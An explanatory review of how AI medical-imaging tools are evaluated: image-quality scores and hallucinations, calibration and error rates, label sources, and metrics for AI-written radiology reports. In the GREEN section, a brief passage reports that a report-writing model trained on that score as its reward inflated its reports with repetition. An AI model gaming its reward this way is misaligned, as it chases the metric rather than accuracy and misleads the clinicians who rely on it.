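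Images with higher scores also generally received better ratings from radiologists in a study of breast MRI. In *Accelerating breast MRI acquisition with generative AI models*, Okolie, Dirrichs and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 9,549 examinations and tested it on 100 others. Two radiologists compared each reconstruction with the original and rated the match from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.8 when the network had half of the data, 4.0 with a fifth and 2.6 with a twentieth. PSNR and SSIM also fell as the network was given less data.

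That agreement is not very surprising, because the radiologists judged similarity to the original, which PSNR and SSIM also measure. Okolie and colleagues did not test whether anyone could still diagnose cancer from the images, and they warn that a generative network might misrepresent a malignant lesion. Some of their reconstructions looked realistic but differed from the original anatomy.

In the studies where the scores did well, the damage affected much of the image and ranged from barely noticeable to severe. An average over the whole image then reflects what a radiologist would notice. A developer can reasonably use PSNR or SSIM to detect that a training run has failed or that an acceleration factor is far too high. The scores are much less useful for choosing between two good methods or checking whether one of them preserves small strokes. They also need a good reference image. If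 the patient moved during the reference scan, a better reconstruction could receive a worse score.

An image-quality score that matches radiologists' confidence for one purpose may not match it for another. In *Correlation of objective image quality metrics with radiologists' diagnostic confidence*, Pryde, Rioux and colleagues (2025) found that the relationship between scores and confidence depended on the diagnostic task, using brain scans from 16 stroke patients and two healthy volunteers.

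### Sharper images with missing or invented structure

Researchers use "hallucination" for a false structure that a reconstruction adds, and often also for a real one that it removes. Older types of artifact, such as streaks around a metal implant, are usually obvious, but a hallucination can look like normal anatomy or a real lesion, so a radiologist may have no reason to doubt it.

Delfino and colleagues give an example using a real brain scan with a simulated lesion added, so they know the lesion should be visible. At fourfold acceleration, it was visible in both a conventional reconstruction and an AI one. At eightfold acceleration, it vanished from both. The conventional image was so poor that a radiologist would probably have distrusted it, but the AI image looked good enough for diagnosis. The eightfold AI image also had a lower error than the conventional fourfold image, in which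 the lesion was still visible.

Jensen and colleagues found a similar mismatch in patients with liver metastases, tumours that have spread to the liver from elsewhere. Their study, described by Delfino and colleagues, compared standard CT with AI-reconstructed CT at a reduced radiation dose. Three readers gave the AI images a slightly higher average quality rating, 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, but detected only 136 of 161 metastases on them, compared with 159 on the standard images. The study did not test the dose and the software separately, so the lower dose may have caused some or all of the difference in detection.

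AI reconstruction can also invent findings. Delfino and colleagues cite a 30-year-old man whose AI-reconstructed hip MRI showed cartilage damage that did not exist. Noordman and colleagues report that even the three methods radiologists ranked highest in the 2020 fastMRI challenge created false features. Asking radiologists which image looks best therefore does not protect against hallucinations, especially if they cannot compare the image with a complete scan.

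A reconstruction can agree with the scanner's measurements and still contain errors. Developers sometimes argue that this agreement makes a reconstruction safe, and they test it by converting the finished image back into k-space and comparing it with the recorded data. But a fast scan leaves part of the image undetermined, and Mai and colleagues point out that changes confined to that part cannot affect this comparison. A network could add a blood vessel or remove a lesion there without contradicting any measurement. Faster scans leave more room for such errors.

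### Testing whether readers can still find the disease

Task-based assessment measures image quality by how well an observer can perform a stated diagnostic task. In the stroke example, the task might be to find acute infarcts smaller than 10 mm. Researchers select patients with and without such infarcts and confirm each diagnosis with something other than the images being tested, such as a different type of scan or an expert panel. Radiologists then read the conventional and AI versions without knowing the diagnoses, and the researchers count the infarcts found and the false alarms for each version.

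An erased infarct counts as a miss in this test, however good the rest of the brain looks, and the results are in terms radiologists already use. But the test takes a lot of expert time, and its results may not apply to other diseases or scanner settings. For example, a method that preserves large tumours could still lose tiny bleeds.

A rare failure can also be easy to miss in a small study. Mai and colleagues describe a comparison by Lang and colleagues of a two-minute AI-assisted brain MRI with a ten-minute conventional one in 66 pairs of examinations. Two neuroradiologists reached the same main diagnosis in 65 pairs, which is encouraging for such a short scan. In the other pair, a possible tiny stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. That scan used thicker slices, so the AI may not have been the cause. One case is too few to estimate how often this happens, but an overall quality rating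 could miss this kind of lesion.

Software can replace the human reader with a mathematical one, known as a model observer. The researcher specifies a lesion, for example a faint spot 5 mm across, and produces many reconstructions with and without it. The software then calculates a template that gives each pixel a weight, chosen to separate the two groups as well as possible despite the noise. Multiplying an image's pixels by these weights and adding up the results gives a single number, t. If t varies by about the same amount in both groups, the detectability of the lesion is:

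d′ = (average t with the lesion − average t without it) / standard deviation of t

If the reconstruction always erases the lesion, the two averages are equal and d′ is zero. PSNR would barely change, because it weights all pixels equally.

Medical physicists developed model observers decades before current AI methods, but Mai and colleagues found none in the 263 studies they reviewed. They may have missed a few because their search terms did not include the names of these techniques. Model observers are harder to use with AI reconstruction. The researcher has to specify the lesion and describe the background statistically, but a network may alter different brains in different ways. For example, a good result for a round 5 mm spot would not rule out the network inventing a blood vessel.

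### Training a network on radiologists' rankings

Another approach is to build a better automatic score from radiologists' choices. Tang and colleagues, whose study Mai and colleagues summarise, had seven radiologists rank artificially corrupted images by quality, then trained networks to predict the rankings. The networks matched the radiologists' choices 75% and 79% of the time, while the radiologists agreed with each other only 62% of the time. This is possible because a network can learn the preferences that most radiologists share without copying each one's inconsistencies.

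Such a score should reflect radiologists' preferences better than PSNR does, and developers can also use it to train reconstruction networks. But Jensen's readers slightly preferred the CT images on which they missed more metastases, and a network trained on their ratings would presumably score those images higher too. Tang and colleagues also used artificial corruptions instead of real AI reconstructions, so their training data may not have included any convincing hallucinations.

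### Searching an image for hallucinations

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), a method that searches an image for suspicious places instead of scoring the whole image.

1. The software places a small window, 64 by 64 pixels for CT, over the same spot in the AI image and in a reference image from a complete scan.
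2. A Fourier transform separates each patch into spatial frequencies, which the software groups into rings (q) from coarse to fine.
3. For each ring, it calculates how well the two patches match: FRC(q) = Σ(F₁ · F₂*) / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²). F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate (a standard step when multiplying such values), and each sum covers all the points in the ring. A perfect match gives 1.
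4. The match normally gets worse towards the finest details, which are mostly noise. The software finds the frequency at which it drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI.
5. If the match breaks down too early, among the medium-sized details, the software draws a red box around the patch. The window then moves on.

The researchers used known hallucinations to set the cut-off for what counts as too early. For CT, they marked false structures in five images after consulting a medical officer, then chose a cut-off that would let the method detect them.

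Kc and colleagues used the method to compare two networks that sharpen low-resolution CT images. On one set of 188 images, the newer network had higher PSNR (36.1 dB against 33.7) and SSIM (0.88 against 0.86). Yet the method flagged 901 of the newer network's 12,032 patches, compared with 787 of the older network's. In one image from the older network, a single loop of bowel appeared as two. In another, fat looked as dark as air, which could alarm a radiologist because air outside the bowel may mean that the bowel has burst.

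Red boxes mark places to check, and some are false alarms. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may account for some of the newer network's extra boxes. The method also flagged 39% of patches after ordinary enlargement without AI, compared with about 7% for the networks, probably because lost detail triggers a box as invented detail does. It missed some hallucinations, though it often caught them in neighbouring slices. All the CT test images and the five images used for tuning came from the same patient, so the method may do worse on other people.

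The need for a reference also limits where the method can help. Developers can run it on research scans with complete data. In the clinic, if a patient has had only the fast scan, there is no complete scan to compare it with, so the method cannot show the radiologist where the image is wrong.

### What to tell the radiologist

A radiologist who sees "SSIM 0.94" next to a brain scan learns that the method's images closely matched its reference images on average, probably in scans of other people. This does not help the radiologist answer the question on the request form, such as whether the patient has had a small stroke.

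A result from a task-based test would be more useful. For the liver CT method, it could read: "Readers found 136 of 161 liver metastases on reduced-dose AI images and 159 on standard-dose images." A radiologist looking for metastases could use this to decide to request a standard-dose scan. The note should also give the size of the lesions in the test and name any important diseases the test did not cover, since a good result for tumours is little evidence of how well the method shows tiny bleeds.

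For many products, this information may not exist. Delfino and colleagues explain that the FDA often clears imaging devices for general use based on laboratory measurements and overall image quality. Manufacturers usually do not have to supply results for particular diagnostic tasks, though they can do so to support a more specific claim. Clearance therefore does not show that a device was tested for every diagnostic task, and a hospital can ask the manufacturer which ones it tested.

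Each scan should also carry a label saying that AI reconstructed or enhanced it, ideally with the acceleration factor or dose reduction. Without one, a radiologist may assume from a smooth, sharp image that the scanner collected plenty of data. Kaufman and Kirsh's distinction between doubt about a finding and doubt about its meaning is useful here, because reconstruction can make it uncertain whether a finding is real and whether a scan that looks normal is missing an abnormality. If the patient's symptoms strongly suggest a stroke and the accelerated scan shows nothing, the radiologist might repeat the relevant sequence without acceleration.

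Some systems add an uncertainty map, which colours the regions where the network's output is least certain. The map could direct attention to a doubtful spot, but Mai and colleagues warn that a network can report very low uncertainty in a region where it has removed a lesion. A radiologist should not take low uncertainty as proof that nothing is missing from a region.

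## Accuracy figures, confidence scores and words of certainty

An AI system that interprets a scan usually gives the radiologist a flag or a score, and its developer publishes figures for its accuracy. A radiologist looking at a flagged scan wants to know how likely this patient is to have the disease. The usual accuracy figures don't give this probability directly. To work it out, the radiologist also needs the prevalence, the share of patients in that setting who have the disease.

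### What the usual figures measure

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the system flags. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. Both depend on the cut-off, the score at which the system flags a patient. In the studies that *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed, the mammography product Transpara had a sensitivity of 0.83 to 0.92 at a cut-off of 7 and 0.77 to 0.88 at a cut-off of 9. The higher cut-off missed more cancers but raised fewer false alarms.

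The AUC, or area under the curve, summarises a model's performance across all cut-offs. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. With an AUC of 0.90, the diseased case scores higher in 90% of such pairs. But a radiologist reads one scan at a time, and the AUC does not give the probability that a particular scan shows disease. The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would leave it unchanged.

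Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the event occurs. If a calibrated model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of pneumonia, about 30% of them have it. Researchers often summarise the mismatch as the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort patients into bins by stated probability and compare each bin's average with its actual disease rate:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) · |actual rate − average stated probability|

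Of these measures, calibration comes closest to what the radiologist wants, but it describes a model's performance in a particular group of patients and may not hold elsewhere. A useless model can also be well calibrated. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish patients who have the disease from those who don't.

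### How likely is disease in a flagged scan?

Suppose a system has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital runs it on 1,000 scans. The table shows the results for a rare disease and a common one.

| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Diseased patients flagged | 9 | 180 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 99 | 80 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 9 of 108 (8.3%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
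| Unflagged patients who have the disease | 1 of 892 (0.1%) | 20 of 740 (2.7%) |

The system is equally accurate in both columns. At 1% prevalence, healthy patients outnumber sick ones by so much that a 10% false-alarm rate produces 11 false flags for every correct one.

The share of flagged patients who have the disease is the positive predictive value. The rest make up the false discovery rate (FDR), which is 91.7% in the first column and 31% in the second. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged patients who have the disease after all. With prevalence p, sensitivity Se and specificity Sp:

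FDR = (1 − Sp)(1 − p) / [(1 − Sp)(1 − p) + Se · p]

FOR = (1 − Se) · p / [(1 − Se) · p + Sp · (1 − p)]

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the share of flagged patients who are healthy. The false omission rate (FOR) is the share of unflagged patients who have the disease.

Real screening figures can be even more lopsided. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, applied Mirai, an open-source breast cancer model, to 114,229 past mammograms. Cancer followed within a year of 864 of them (0.76%). At a cut-off of 0.20, sensitivity was 74% and specificity 75%. The model flagged 29,009 mammograms. Cancer followed 641 of these, so the FDR was 97.8%. Cancer also followed 223 of the 85,220 unflagged mammograms, an FOR of 0.26%.

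A radiologist can judge an error rate much better with the human figure beside it. An FDR of 97.8% sounds alarming on its own, but most women whom radiologists recall after screening do not have cancer either. In the same data, radiologists recalled 9,892 women, of whom 716 had cancer, an FDR of 92.8%. Radiologists had also missed 82 of the 223 cancers that the model left unflagged.

A low FOR is easy to achieve when disease is rare. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports that a commercial mammography system had a negative predictive value, which is 1 minus the FOR, of about 99.8% to 99.9%. A system that labeled every mammogram in Bernstein's data normal would have had a negative predictive value of 99.2%.

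The formulas also assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes, which may not be true for human readers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared two readings of the same 758 mammography exams, half of them with cancer. In routine screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had flagged 34% of these exams. Other radiologists, reading them without AI in a study where cancer was common, flagged 59%. Sensitivity was 64% in routine screening and 84% in the study, while specificity was 96% in routine screening and 67% in the study. Some of the gap may come from the different radiologists, but a hospital should be wary of putting sensitivity and specificity from a reader study into the formulas with its own prevalence.

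### Attaching error rates to a score

*A universal translator for AI scores* proposes printing the false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR) beside each AI score. It estimates both rates from 130,712 mammograms, using cut-offs across the score range of an open-source program. From the low end of that range to the high end, the FDR fell from 99.27% to 60.98% and the FOR rose from 0.03% to 0.65%. Even at the highest cut-off, about six in ten flagged mammograms showed no cancer.

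These rates describe everyone on one side of a cut-off, so they can mislead a radiologist about a patient whose score is close to it. In Bernstein's data, 2.2% of all women who scored above 0.20 had cancer. Among the 6,099 who scored above 0.20 and no higher than 0.25, there were 54 cancers, or 0.9%, only slightly above the 0.76% in the whole group. Telling the radiologist of one of these 6,099 women that "2.2% of flagged patients have cancer" would more than double her apparent risk. For an individual scan, the cancer rate among patients with similar scores is more informative.

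*Is a score enough?* hypothesizes that radiologists would make better decisions if they saw these rates. It argues that a score alone is hard to use because scores vary between AI systems, radiologists interpret them differently, and nobody tells radiologists how the scores are distributed.

The evidence on disclosure comes from jurors. Bernstein led an experiment, described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged an imaginary lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. Some participants read that no AI was involved, while others read that an AI system had also missed the abnormality or had found it. Some of those who read about AI also learned its error rate, an FOR of 1% if it had missed the abnormality or an FDR of 50% if it had found it. The percentages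 below come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, FOR of 1% | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, FDR of 50% | 48.8% | 73.1% |

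Participants judged the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. Disclosing the FDR removed this effect for the brain bleed but only reduced it for the cancer. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that an error rate corrects this. The low FOR may have helped the radiologist because participants concluded that the abnormality was hard to see if a system that rarely misses anything had missed it too.

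The participants read short summaries and gave individual verdicts, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and deliberate. The experiment's FDR of 50% is far below the 97.8% in the mammography data, so it does not show how jurors would respond to a rate typical of screening. A rate that makes a juror more forgiving would not necessarily help a radiologist decide which flags to dismiss.

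### Who decides whether the model was right

All these figures require a reference standard, the answer that researchers treat as correct. For chest X-rays, it often comes from the original written report, because software can extract labels from thousands of reports with little manual work. Experts can also label the images directly. Fytas and colleagues, whose comparison of image-quality scores appears above, also tested whether the choice between these two sources changes which diagnostic model ranks highest.

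The researchers took 650 chest X-ray studies from Cambridge. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants separately labelled the reports without seeing the images. The researchers then calculated each model's AUC against both sets of labels.

The labels taken from the reports often disagreed with the experts' labels. Of 148 reports that mentioned consolidation, 93 belonged to X-rays that the experts had not labelled positive for it. For atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, 123 of the 165 images that the experts labelled positive had no positive label from the report. A radiologist writing a report may call a pale patch "consolidation" because they know the patient has a fever, while an expert without that history may only be willing to call it an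 "opacity". A radiologist may also see a little atelectasis but leave it out of the report because it isn't relevant to the doctor's question.

Changing the labels changed the winner for both findings.

| Finding and model | AUC against image labels | AUC against report labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidation, JFH | 0.90 (1st) | 0.77 (13th) |
| Atelectasis, MRM-CUH | 0.77 (1st) | 0.74–0.77 (4th) |
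| Atelectasis, GLORIA-G-CUH | 0.73 (9th) | 0.77–0.81 (1st) |

The ranges in the last column cover the two consultants' separate readings of the reports. The fall from first to 13th overstates the difference between the models, because the best AUC for consolidation against report labels was only 0.81 and the uncertainty ranges overlap. JFH's own drop from 0.90 to 0.77 is much harder to attribute to chance. Rankings for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) hardly changed, probably because effusion is easier to recognise without the patient's history. MRM-CUH also had the best average across the four main findings whichever labels the researchers used.

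Part of the difference may come from training. The models that did best against the report labels had extra training on about 13,000 Cambridge X-rays labelled from reports, and JFH had not. Those models may have learned something about how Cambridge radiologists write as well as about lungs.

Scoring a model against image labels shows whether it detects what is visible, while scoring it against report labels shows whether it agrees with a radiologist who knew the clinical context. Fytas and colleagues do not say that either source is better in general. A hospital reading "AUC 0.90 for consolidation" should therefore ask which kind of label the developer used. The same applies to an FDR, because a flag counted as false when checked against the report may be counted as true when checked against the image.

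### Why 0.82 may not mean 82%

Many classifiers finish by passing an internal total, z, through a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A total of 1.5 becomes 0.82. The result looks like a probability, but the function does not guarantee that 82% of patients with that score have the disease. Scores may be far too high if, for example, the developer trained the model on a collection in which half the patients were ill. Mirai's scores were clearly not literal probabilities in Bernstein's data. If they had been, at least 20% of the women above the 0.20 cut-off would have had cancer, but only 2.2% did.

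A vendor's score from 1 to 100 may be a ranking rather than a probability of cancer. Suppose a score above 90 marks the most suspicious tenth of screening mammograms. Among 1,000 women, 100 would score above 90, and if ten of the 1,000 have cancer, even a perfect ranking would give that top group a cancer rate of at most 10%. Some systems add a percent sign, which makes readers more likely to mistake a ranking for a probability. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a case where the software marked regions with "suspicion of malignancy" scores of 35% and 10%. A radiologist could easily read 35% as a one-in-three chance of cancer, which is justified only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes.

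Recalibration uses past cases with known outcomes to turn scores into probabilities. In histogram binning, if 200 past scans scored between 0.80 and 0.85 and 60 of those patients had the disease, a new scan that scores 0.82 gets a probability of 30%. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·s + b))

In Platt scaling, s is the model's score, and software chooses a and b to fit the past outcomes. The method normally keeps the scans in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. Binning gives every scan in a bin the same probability, which discards the differences between their scores. Neither method makes the model better at recognising disease, and both need many diseased cases. Bernstein needed more than 100,000 mammograms to obtain 864 cancer cases.

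The result also belongs to the population that supplied those cases. If the disease looks the same in two hospitals but differs in prevalence, a simple correction applies to the odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

new odds = old odds · (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

Suppose a score of 0.82 is a well-calibrated probability in an emergency department where 20% of patients have the disease. In a screening clinic with 1% prevalence, an identical image would get the same raw score, but the probability of disease would be about 16%. The radiologist in the clinic needs the 16% figure.

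### Turning a probability into a category

Once a score is a trustworthy probability, software can convert it to a category in a standard scoring system such as BI-RADS. A 1% chance of cancer would fall in category 3 and a 5% chance in category 4. The category comes with a recommended action for the radiologist, which a score of 0.05 alone does not provide.

Converting a probability to a category discards much of the detail. Chances of 3% and 90% both fall in category 4, unless the software also uses the category's subdivisions. A shift from 1.9% to 2.1% changes the recommendation from follow-up to biopsy, though few models could reliably distinguish those risks. The category also lacks the description of the mass that a radiologist would give first, so a colleague has no named features to check on the image. Showing the probability with the category would at least reveal how close the case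 was to a boundary.

Vendors also create their own categories, and where they set the boundaries can matter more than the names they choose. One system described in Diagnostic Imaging sorts mammograms into low, intermediate and elevated risk. If only "elevated" led to a recall, the AI would recall 14% of women screened with standard digital mammography. Including "intermediate" would raise this to 41.8%, compared with 7.2% for radiologists. The "intermediate" category therefore covers more than a quarter of these mammograms, which a radiologist could hardly guess from the word alone.

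### What radiologists mean by "likely"

Radiologists rarely express their uncertainty in numbers. They write that an opacity "may represent" pneumonia or is "consistent with" it, and the referring doctor uses these words to decide whether to order another test. The doctor can misunderstand them, because "consistent with pneumonia" might mean that the radiologist is nearly sure, or only that nothing on the film rules pneumonia out.

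*Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) considers it unreliable to ask experts what probability each phrase conveys and put the answers in a table. It cites studies by Hobby and colleagues (2000) and Shinagare and colleagues (2019) in which experts gave inconsistent ratings. It adds that a phrase's certainty also depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, "probably pneumonia" conveys a different certainty from "probably pneumonia given patient history". The paper therefore sets out to assign a probability to each of 2,066 tentative findings in their full sentences.

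*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) keeps the phrases but gives each one a spread of probabilities instead of a single value. "Maybe" might be represented by a curve called Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 50%, falls to zero at 0% and 100%, and has about 69% of its area between 25% and 75%. The spread allows for a single reader's vagueness and for differences between readers. For radiology, Wang and colleagues fitted such curves to a survey of how radiologists interpret common phrases.

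They then checked whether radiologists' certainty phrases matched the actual findings, using 2,662 pairs of reports from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, each pair covering a chest X-ray and a matching CT. The X-ray report served as the prediction and the CT report as the answer, because CT shows more detail. A language model extracted the findings and certainty phrases. To calculate the ECE, the researchers spread each "maybe" across many probability bins in proportion to its curve.

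Radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used low-certainty phrases such as "possibly", since the finding was present more often than the phrase implies. They tended to be overconfident when they used phrases such as "likely". They were generally underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection. Individual radiologists also preferred different phrases, with one favouring "may" and another "likely".

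Wang and colleagues also built a method that recommends wording changes. For every pair of phrases, it calculates how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other. It then searches for the set of replacements that reduces the error most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. It recommended replacing some uses of "present" and "likely" with "may" for edema, and some uses of "absent" with "may" for atelectasis. These changes reduced the calibration error on reports not used for tuning.

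A radiologist would have trouble following the advice in full. The method can recommend changing 30% of someone's uses of "likely" to "maybe", but it works from the words alone and cannot identify which uses to change. The researchers acknowledge that more hedging can improve calibration while making reports less useful. They leave open whether radiologists would accept such suggestions or could adjust their habits.

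The study measures overconfidence by comparing a radiologist's words with their meaning in a survey of other radiologists, so someone who uses "likely" for anything above 50% might have an accurate view of the risk and still look overconfident. The effect on the doctor who reads the report is much the same, but the remedy is an agreed scale of phrases rather than better judgement. The patients were probably unusual too, because most people who have a chest X-ray do not go on to have a CT.

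### Numbers, phrases or both

An AI system that writes text could state its confidence as a number or as a phrase. Wang and colleagues compared the two in language models from 2024, using general science questions (SciQ) and questions designed to catch common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Each model chose its phrases from a fixed list. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE); lower is better.

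| Model and questions | Numbers | Phrases | Numbers after Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SciQ | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, SciQ | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, TruthfulQA | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, SciQ | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Before any correction, the phrases were better calibrated than the numbers in all six comparisons. After Platt scaling, the numbers were better calibrated than the uncorrected phrases in four of the six. Developers could therefore have obtained much of the phrases' advantage by recalibrating the numbers. The models are now old and none of the questions involved a scan, so these results are weak evidence about current radiology systems.

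The phrases' good scores were measured using definitions from GPT-4o, which had written the list and assigned probabilities to each phrase. Calibration was worse with meanings taken from a survey of people. A radiologist who reads "likely" in a draft report will apply the human meaning, so a model can be well calibrated by its own definitions and still mislead the reader.

The best option is probably to give both a number and a phrase, with the number determining the phrase. Software would first recalibrate the model's score on local patients, then choose a phrase from a scale that the hospital has published. The output might read: "Consolidation likely. Of 100 emergency patients here with similar scores, about 70 had it on CT." The radiologist can put the phrase straight into a report, and can see from the count what "likely" means, which patients it refers to and that CT was the reference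 standard. The wording also makes clear that the doubt is about whether consolidation is present, not what caused it. Experiments that vary the confidence radiologists see can test whether such a display improves diagnoses.

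## Scoring AI-written reports by their clinical errors

Developers usually judge AI-written draft reports by comparing them with the reports radiologists have already written for the same scans. They call the radiologist's report the reference and the AI's draft the candidate. A test can include thousands of scans, so software does most of the comparing.

### Counting shared words

The oldest scores count the words that the two reports share. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the candidate's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. ROUGE comes from text summarization, and one common version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between.

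Suppose the reference reads "There is no pneumothorax". A pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, and it can make the lung collapse.

| Candidate | Correct? | BLEU (words and word pairs) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a pneumothorax | No | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| No air in the pleural space | Yes | 0 | 0.20 |

The first candidate invents a pneumothorax, but it shares three of its four words and one of its three word pairs ("there is") with the reference. BLEU combines these fractions as √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.50. The second candidate is correct, but it scores 0 because it shares only the word "no" and no word pairs with the reference.

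*RadSEM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several scores on 599 statements of findings, each paired with one rewrite that kept the meaning and one that reversed it. The single-word version of BLEU scored the correct rewrite higher for 56% of the statements and ROUGE-L did so for 47%, both about as good as the 50% expected from guessing.

### Labels, entities and error counts

CheXbert is a program that checks a report for 13 common chest conditions and adds a 14th label if the report mentions no abnormality. It is run on both reports, and the score measures how similar the two sets of labels are. The invented pneumothorax now lowers the score, because the label is positive for one report and negative for the other. But the labels leave out side and size, so a tiny pneumothorax on the right and a large one on the left count as full agreement. Findings outside the list don't affect the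 score.

RadGraph F1 keeps more detail. A program called RadGraph extracts the clinical words from each report, labels them (for example, as an observation that is present, absent or uncertain) and links related words. RadGraph F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the words and one for the links. Each F1 score combines the share of the candidate's items that match the reference with the share of the reference's items that match the candidate.

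Suppose the reference report contains "small left pneumothorax" and RadGraph links both adjectives to the noun. A candidate with "small right pneumothorax" matches two of three words and one of two links, which gives (0.67 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.58. A candidate with "tiny left pneumothorax" also gets 0.58. The first error could lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the chest, while the second would not affect treatment.

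RadCliQ combines several scores to predict how many errors radiologists would count. Its first version used BLEU and RadGraph F1:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559·B − 0.526·G

B and G are the two scores, rescaled so that an average report gets 0 and a report one standard deviation above average gets 1. The formula therefore predicts 1.64 errors for an average report and 0.56 for one that is a standard deviation better on both scores. It predicts only the number of errors, so a developer cannot use it to find out what they are.

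Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, had a language model find the errors directly. The model receives both reports and sorts the errors into six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not contain, and an omitted comparison. It also decides whether each error is clinically significant, explains it in a sentence and counts the findings that match. The score is:

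GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Three matched findings and one significant error give a score of 0.75. The model's instructions, reprinted in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), are contradictory because they require a count of false and missing findings but limit the evaluation to findings that appear in both reports.

The formula can also be exploited, because every extra matched finding raises the score of a draft that contains errors. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used GREEN as the reward for training a report-writing model. The reports became up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

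### Matching the reports finding by finding

RadSEM, which Yang and colleagues released in June 2026, gives the language model narrower jobs and leaves the scoring to ordinary code.

1. The language model rewrites the findings section of each report as a list of single statements, such as "Spine has mild scoliosis".
2. It pairs statements that mean the same thing. Two statements that cannot both be true may not form a pair, so "no pneumothorax" earns no credit against "pneumothorax".
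3. The code gives each pair up to 1 point. If one statement is broader than the other, for instance "lung" instead of "left upper lobe", the credit falls to a third. Missing details such as size can reduce it further.
4. The code calculates F1 = 2M / (2M + U), where M is the total credit and U is the number of unmatched statements in both reports. It does this separately for abnormal and normal statements, and the final score is 90% abnormal and 10% normal.

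In Yang and colleagues' example, a draft chest X-ray report described the spine and the aortic knob (part of the main artery's outline) as normal, but the reference reported mild scoliosis and a prominent knob. The other four abnormal statements and 15 normal ones matched. The abnormal F1 is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.80, the normal F1 is 30 / (30 + 2) = 0.94, and the final score is 0.81. A developer can read the list of unmatched statements to see which errors lowered the score.

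To test the RadSEM metric, the researchers made five versions of each of 2,448 real reports. The first changed only the wording. The next three turned one, two and then all of the abnormal findings into normal ones, and the last reversed every statement. RadSEM scored the five versions in the right order for 81.9% of the reports, compared with 5.3% for GREEN. Single-word BLEU rated the fully reversed report above the all-normal one 65% of the time, because reversing the normal statements brought back words for abnormalities.

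The test suits RadSEM unusually well because the researchers altered the reports one statement at a time, which is also how the metric compares them, and because GPT-5 helped both write and score the altered reports. Radiologists did not systematically check the pairings.

RadSEM also gives every abnormal finding equal weight. If the draft in the example had missed a pneumothorax and a tumour instead of a curved spine and a prominent artery, it would still have scored 0.81.

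### Weighting errors by their consequences

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) gives each abnormal finding a weight based on what a doctor would have to do about it. An urgent finding counts 1, a non-urgent finding that changes treatment or follow-up counts 0.5, and one that needs no action counts 0.25. Harmless findings that are normal for the patient's age count 0. The language model also receives the patient's age and the reason for the scan, so calcium in the aorta counts 0 in a 75-year-old but can count 0.5 in a 25-year-old, in whom it is unusual.

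If the score is not negative, the formula is:

score = (credit for correct findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

Suppose a patient has a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air puts dangerous pressure on the heart and lungs, and a harmless extra rib in the neck. The pneumothorax has a weight of 1 and the rib has a weight of 0.25. A draft that reports only the pneumothorax scores 1 / 1.25 = 0.80, while one that reports only the rib scores 0.20. A simple count of findings would rate them equally. When the reference contains abnormalities that carry weight, a draft that calls everything normal scores 0, and a draft whose false findings have more total weight than its correct ones scores below 0.

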